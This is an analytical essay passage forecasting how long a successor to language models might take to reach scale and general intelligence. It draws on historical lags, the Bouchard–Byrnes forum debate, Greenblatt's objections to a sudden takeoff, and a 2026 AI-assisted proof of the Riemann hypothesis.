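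As a simplified example, suppose each wait is equally likely to be three, nine or 27 years, so each has a median of nine. The nine equally likely combinations total 6, 12, 12, 18, 30, 30, 36, 36 and 54 years. The median total is 30 years, although the two medians add up to 18. The total is higher because one long wait is enough to make it long, while a short total requires both waits to be short. Bernhardsson gives a similar example from software, where three tasks with a median of one week each have a combined median of almost four weeks.

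The Lindy distribution has an infinite average, because very long waits are just likely enough to dominate it. The same is true of the Student-t forecast for the lag. So although averages can be added, they don't help here, and only medians and ranges are meaningful.

Adding the percentiles of the two periods distorts the early dates most. There is a 25% chance that the idea will appear within three years and a 25% chance that the lag will be 3.6 years or less, but only about an 11% chance that the total will be 6.6 years or less. The total has a 25% chance of being less than about 12 or 13 years and a 25% chance of exceeding 64 years.

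However, the two waits may not be independent, because AI systems could shorten both if they become very good at research. In the extreme case, the discovery wait and the lag always fall at the same percentile of their respective distributions. The medians then add up to a total of 18 years, with a 25% chance of 6.6 years or less. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence.

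Growth in research effort also affects the forecast. If the median discovery wait is 3.2 years, as in the example above, and the wait is independent of the lag, the median total is about 15 years, with a 25% chance that it is under about eight. Most of that time is lag, so even very fast discovery would not bring the successor to scale quickly unless the lag were also short.

### If the idea is already in print

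Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to pursue world models. He is in effect betting that the idea that will succeed language models has already been published. If he is right, its lag began almost four years ago, with the image version of January 2023.

The method has not reached scale after 3.9 years, so its lag must be longer than that. The median of lags longer than 3.9 years is about 15 years, so the median time remaining is about 11 years, slightly more than for an idea published today. If the lag were certain to be 9.4 years, 5.5 years would remain.

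When lags are log-normal, an idea that has already waited four years can have longer left to wait than it did at publication. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a study of how long stored facts stay current, points out that under this distribution the yearly chance of an event that hasn't happened yet rises to a peak and then falls. For a log-normal curve fitted to the five lags, the peak comes about three and a half years after publication. After that, an idea that is still waiting is increasingly likely to be one of the slow ones. After 12 years, the median time remaining would be about 17 years.

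The calculation uses only the idea's age, and assumes that the idea will eventually succeed and that it started with LeCun's 2023 paper. A strong new result from AMI would be much better evidence than age, and could justify cutting the estimate by years. The table compares this case with the others.

| Situation today | 25% chance of reaching scale within (years) | 50% chance within (years) |
|---|---|---|
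| The key idea appears today | 3.6 | 9.4 |
| The key idea appeared almost four years ago | 4 | 11 |
| The idea is still to come, with research effort growing by 20% a year | 8 | 15 |
| The idea is still to come, by Lindy's law | 12–13 | 27 |

The estimates in the table differ most by whether the idea for the successor already exists. A forecaster who gave even odds to the second and fourth rows would get a median of about 18 years, with a 25% chance of seven years or less. So the forecast depends more on whether any of today's candidates is the right one than on most of the choices about how to date old papers.

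### Dominance is not general intelligence

Every lag used here ends when a method becomes dominant or has a decisive success in its field. In computer vision, for example, *Citations Are Late* (2026) reports that the share of papers relying on hand-designed image features fell from 45% to 1% between 2010 and 2019, while the share using deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79%. Few fields see a more complete takeover, but these networks were still programs for processing images.

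A forecast of AGI therefore needs a third wait, G, from the successor's dominance to general intelligence, for a total of D + L + G. Past cases are very little help in estimating G, because other methods overtook convolutional networks and LSTMs before either came near general intelligence. The transformer had its decisive success with GPT-3 in May 2020, so its G is already more than six years. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the transformer will have taken about seven years to go from dominance to something close to AGI.

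A successor might need less time than that, especially if, as Alexander argues, most of the scaling up is already done. G could even be zero. If one company developed the successor in secret, its first decisive success might already count as AGI, and most researchers would switch to the method only afterwards. But a successor could also take over one field, such as robotics, and stay there for years, as deep reinforcement learning did in games.

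## The argument over how fast a successor would scale

People have derived lags of seven and 41 years from the same history of deep learning. Both figures come from an argument in October 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. Yarrow Bouchard had posted there that AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely. Even if somebody soon discovered the right successor to language models, Bouchard wrote, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, objected in the comments.

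Both doubt that scaling up language models will produce AGI, so they were arguing only about what comes next. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025), published a few weeks later, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000.

### Seven years or 41

Byrnes pointed out that most people in 2018 would have called an accurate forecast of language models' growth absurd. The method then amounted to a paper or two, and the best AI couldn't pass a school science test for 13-year-olds. Within seven years, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on language models, researchers had posted 40,000 papers about them, and the models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes didn't think this proved that a successor would scale as fast. Because some things in AI take less than seven years and others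 take more, he suggested starting with odds near 50–50.

Bouchard replied that language models had not become AGI in those seven years. Most people who expected them to do so thought it would take another two to seven, which makes nine to 14 years from the first paper even if they are right. If they are wrong, the example shows only that AI can improve a lot in seven years, which Bouchard already accepted. This is a good objection, especially to Byrnes, who thinks language models will never become AGI. Byrnes's seven years cover the transformer's rise to dominance and several years of scaling, but not the arrival of AGI, which is what he was forecasting.

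Bouchard's own examples have the same problem. One runs from the publication of backpropagation in Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis to AlexNet in 2012, which is 42 years, though she counted 41. The other runs from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of networks of neurons, to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol 73 years later. Neither ends with AGI, and both start too early for the common dating rule, because Linnainmaa's thesis wasn't about neural networks and the 1943 model couldn't learn. Bouchard granted that perhaps none of these comparisons was apt, and said her view was an intuition from years of watching the field.

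Bouchard had a better comparison available in the plans of two researchers trying to build a successor. LeCun published a research roadmap in 2022 and said in a 2024 interview that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more. By his estimate, human-level AI would arrive at least 12 years after the paper, and he has perhaps the most reason to be optimistic. Sutton, who also published a plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though it isn't clear whether that includes building it. These are forecasts rather than completed cases, and Bouchard warned against trusting them, but they are about a successor to language models.

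Based on the five past lags, a new method would have a 42% chance of becoming dominant within seven years, close to Byrnes's 50–50. Reaching AGI would presumably take longer than becoming dominant, so 50–50 looks too high for a method whose first paper is only now appearing, though a chance near one in 1,000 looks much too low.

### The first obscure paper and the last

Much of the disagreement disappeared once Byrnes explained that he was counting from a method's last obscure paper, after which the method is too impressive to ignore. He agreed that a method takes far longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Many unfashionable research programmes have been running for a decade or more, and in his view one of them could already be most of the way there.

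Byrnes added that he wouldn't have replied if Bouchard had written "less than 20%" instead of a phrase he took to mean less than 0.1%. Bouchard answered that she had never given a probability for that step. She still thought seven years was very unlikely, but also that nobody could know whether the right idea had already been published.

The histories of four earlier methods show how much the starting point matters.

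| Method | First working paper | Last result before wide interest | Decisive success | Years from the first | Years from the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 2011, DanNet | 2012 | 32 | 1 |
| LSTMs | 1997 | 2009, handwriting prizes | 2015 | 18 | 6 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel | 2022 | 7 | 2 |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2017, the same paper | 2020 | 3 | 3 |
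| **Average** | | | | **15** | **3** |

Some of the dates in the third column are judgement calls that could reasonably move by a few years. Still, the averages differ by a factor of five, and Bouchard and Byrnes could each find support in the same four histories.

The shorter figure is much harder to use in a forecast because the last step before a method takes over is hard to recognize at the time. Nobody could tell in 2011 that DanNet was that step for convolutional networks, or in 1998 that LeNet-5 wasn't. The average of three years is roughly how much warning people would get once a method had become impressive. It can't be used to predict when a method will become impressive, and it covers only the time from then until the method becomes dominant.

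### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes had set out his full view four months earlier in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He estimated that superintelligence was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he stressed that nobody knows. But he expected that going from a method that seems irrelevant to one that is superintelligent would take only zero to two years and zero to 30 person-years of research. In the "AI 2027" scenario, by contrast, AI systems do millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. If Byrnes is right, the successor will look unpromising for nearly all of the time before superintelligence arrives.

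Byrnes expects the successor to work like the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome. With that one brain design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which neuroscientists haven't yet worked out and language models don't have.

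His argument for a short last stretch depends on the difference between imitation and learning from scratch. Imitation makes a language model useful early, even if its progress later stalls. A system that learns from scratch starts with no abilities, and for a long time language models are better at everything it can do. Almost any flaw that would keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from matching people. By the time it does something impressive, the hard problems have been solved, and only more training and some minor research remain.

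Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely from self-play. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but taking it far beyond any human took very little more. Developers could also easily improve an artificial brain in ways that people lack, by making it larger, running it faster, copying it, and merging what the copies had learned.

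Byrnes expects all this to need very little computing power. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could run a system as fast and as capable as a person, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computing power language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so training would take less than 2 × 10^22, about a fifteenth of GPT-3's total. One commenter on the post estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost roughly $200,000 in mid-2025, which would put the cost of a 2 × 10^22 FLOP run at about $13,000. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, and Byrnes doubts that governments could regulate them all.

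Byrnes has not softened this view since. In July 2026 he added a note to the post pointing to his *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which discusses two opinions about machine learning. The first is that researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do with the available chips and data. The second is that a new method leaves room for a huge number of small improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together make it many times more efficient. The last stretch could be short only if the first opinion is right. Byrnes argues that language models are evidence for it, because he estimates that the gains after the transformer come to a factor of ten at most.

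He calls this weak evidence, and it may be weaker than he thinks. His factor of ten leaves out reasoning training and tuning to human preferences, because neither is a gain in efficiency. It also leaves out the work that let models read long documents, which he considers very important but couldn't measure. These advances account for much of the difference between GPT-3 and the models of 2026, and they took a lot of research. A successor might need similar additions after it first became impressive.

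### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that people nearly always get a bad version of a technology before a good one. Researchers might find a brain-like algorithm that works but wastes most of its computing power, and a large company could make up for the waste with a large data centre. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more chips will have trained a weaker system that automates much of AI research.

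Developers could also combine that system with language models, or train it to imitate far more human text than any person reads. Either would make it useful earlier and spread its rise over a longer period. Greenblatt thinks a simple core algorithm doesn't guarantee quick development. The essentials of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but getting from the first language models to today's still took years of research.

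Byrnes doubted that imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, whereas a language model in training learns to say what Bob said in the same situation. Byrnes thought that building this reflex into Alice would probably make her learn less. Greenblatt thought that people do learn from others in a way that resembles imitation, often without noticing, and that a machine could do more of it because it can take in more data. The evidence so far supports Greenblatt on this point. AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the reasoning models all started from human examples and then learned from results, and developers usually take an easy head start when one is available.

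Greenblatt and Byrnes also interpret the history of games differently. Greenblatt pointed out that programs took many years to cross the human range in chess and Go. In chess, 30 years separate Mac Hack VI, which played in amateur tournaments in 1967, from Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov. Yet AlphaGo Zero went from strong human play to somewhat better than the best human between about the 15th and 40th hours of a single training run. The timescales differ because people spent the 30 years developing better methods and faster chips, whereas the 25 hours were spent running a finished method. Byrnes is in effect claiming that a successor will be nearly finished when people first notice it, which the history of games can neither confirm nor rule out.

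Greenblatt also estimated how much more training compute an AI would need to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman ability. He measured ability in standard deviations (SD) of skill among human players. A skilled player might be 2 SD above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 SD above. He estimated that AlphaZero gained two to four SD for each tenfold increase in training compute, so gaining those 5.5 SD would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For general AI, he expected only about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase around the level of top human experts. If that rate held for all 5.5 SD, the gain would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

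Scaling up by a factor of 30 would hardly delay a company with spare data centres, or even a small group that had started on one graphics card. A factor of 40,000 would raise the cost of a $13,000 training run to about $500 million. Better algorithms could replace much of that spending, but Greenblatt expects the delay to come from finding them. Nobody knows which factor would apply to a successor, because the method doesn't exist yet.

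Another commenter argued that natural selection works in small steps, each of which has to help the animal that carries it. So if the brain's algorithm contains, say, 20 separate inventions, a machine with only some of them should already be useful, and researchers might need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a machine with parts missing would still do nothing that language models couldn't, so it wouldn't impress anyone. A third commenter supported him with the analogy of a steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

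Greenblatt thinks sudden jumps are possible but unlikely. In mid-2025 he gave about a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of normal progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He considered both figures rough and thought he might well revise them.

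He also thought the AI industry's huge investments were evidence for a slower rise, because gradual progress would involve heavy spending along the way, while a sudden jump from a basement could happen with or without it. But he judged the spending to be only about twice as likely under gradual progress as under a sudden jump. Evidence of that strength would lower a 50% belief in a sudden jump to 33%, but a 90% belief only to 82%, so unsurprisingly it did not persuade Byrnes.

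### Whether the scaling up is already done

Alexander and Byrnes both argue that a successor would scale faster than language models did because so much of the work is already done. Alexander says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. He argues that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, a leading company could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes points out that before GPT-4 could exist, companies had to build huge data centres and train many people in machine learning and in running one calculation across thousands of chips.

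This argument is convincing for a method like the transformer, which the industry took three years to scale up to GPT-3. At the price quoted above, a run of GPT-3's size would cost about $200,000, which leading companies could approve in an afternoon. They have also learned that making a promising model much bigger is worth trying, which was far from obvious in 2017.

The argument that existing data centres would speed up scaling applies only to the years after a method has proved itself. In the four histories above, those years average three out of 15. If existing data centres cut the three years to one, the average time from first paper to scale would fall only from 15 years to 13. A bigger data centre would not have supplied the better training method that diffusion models lacked until 2020. Plentiful chips may also help researchers find such missing parts sooner, but that benefit is less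 certain.

Alexander and Byrnes also make different assumptions about hardware. The successor Alexander describes would use the data centres that companies have built for language models. The one Byrnes describes would need about ten ordinary AI chips, so those data centres would hardly matter. Small groups have been able to afford that many chips for years, so if Byrnes is right, computing power stopped being the obstacle some time ago and only the idea is missing. A successor could then scale quickly once someone had the idea, but that is no reason to expect the idea soon.

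A successor might also run poorly on present chips. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain depends on moving signals along an enormous number of connections, some of them long, whereas graphics cards are best at arithmetic. The commenter estimated that matching the brain's traffic would take about 5,000 cards, using figures from OpenAI's o3 model that the commenter had not checked. Even if that is right, it would rule out Byrnes's single gaming card but not Alexander's argument, since the largest companies have many times that number. The serious delay would come if a successor ran so badly on present chips that even a large company couldn't make up the difference and had to wait several years for new ones.

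The argument also covered how much existing software would help a successor scale. When Byrnes mentioned PyTorch and JAX, two programming libraries for training neural networks, Bouchard noted that both had come out by the end of 2018. Byrnes replied that he meant their improvement since then, along with all the other software for large training runs. Another commenter expected much of it to be useless for a different kind of AI. Byrnes agreed that some would be, but pointed out that programmers had built general tools such as Docker and Kubernetes for cloud computing, and that these later helped deep learning. Bouchard agreed that general tools would carry over but doubted that software designed around deep learning would. A successor like LeCun's, which still consists of neural networks trained by backpropagation, could keep nearly all of the existing software, while a simulation of the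 cortex might keep much less.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that tuning an early, careless version of a training program can make it 20 times more efficient, and that a threefold gain may remain many months later. So the first attempt at a successor might get only a twentieth of the possible useful work out of its chips. A company could use 20 times as many chips while its engineers improved the program, but a university group couldn't, and might give up on a method that would have worked.

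The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that companies would be willing to switch. Alexander himself says that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale, and in late 2026 the models are still improving that way. Bouchard made a related point about funding. Sutton has said that fundamental AI research is hard to fund, and a less famous researcher with an unusual idea would find it even harder. The existing data centres are also already in use.

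Alexander expects this to change quickly if progress stops, with companies spending a few months trying the proposals they already had and then continuing to scale from where language models left off. DeepSeek followed o1 within four months, which is some precedent for that speed, but it was adding a stage to an existing model, and o1 had already shown that this would work. After a real halt, companies would have many unproven ideas, some of which might look worse than language models until somebody paid for a very large run. A few months seems optimistic, and a year or two more likely. A new method might also have to catch up with language models before it could continue from where they stopped.

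### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes answered the objection that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now, given the money at stake. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared years earlier, but offered some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also gave a mathematical example, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame. He wrote that companies could perhaps have proved it by spending billions of dollars, but not necessarily, and that its difficulty didn't mean the proof had to be complicated.

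On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

Byrnes is still right on the narrow point that something valuable can stay undiscovered for a long time while many clever people look for it. A proof was possible all along, and mathematicians failed to find it for 167 years. But he can no longer use it as an example of a problem that a company might fail to solve despite its resources, because one expert working with a very capable AI solved it in months. That makes the objection he was answering somewhat stronger than it was in June 2025.

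The proof is also complicated. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and a number theorist said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). This is evidence against the hope that hard problems have short answers that nobody has noticed, but it is weak evidence because first proofs are often much longer than they need to be. A shortened version followed within five days (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

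The proof is stronger evidence against another of Byrnes's predictions. He expected language models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, and to play no larger part in finding the next paradigm. Alpöge guided the search for the proof but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). That is a larger role than a search engine plays. In October, OpenAI had released hundreds of new mathematical results, and most came from a single prompt, with no expert guiding the model.

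The proof also weakens Bouchard's case. In an October 2025 post, she suggested asking a language model for a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight, a test she expected it to fail. In October 2026, before the proof, she was still arguing against predictions of superhuman AI in a post called *The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI*.

Forecasters did badly as well. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of forecasters with strong records gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. People who knew the subject well overestimated the wait by decades, which is a reason to be less confident in long estimates for a successor.

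A computer can check a proof, however, so Claude and Alpöge could find out whether each step was valid without waiting for anyone's opinion or a large experiment. Nobody has a comparable program for telling whether an unfinished learning method will lead to general intelligence, and trying it at scale may be the only way to find out. AI that is good at mathematics could therefore produce candidate successors much faster than people can, but the time needed to pick the right one would shrink much less.
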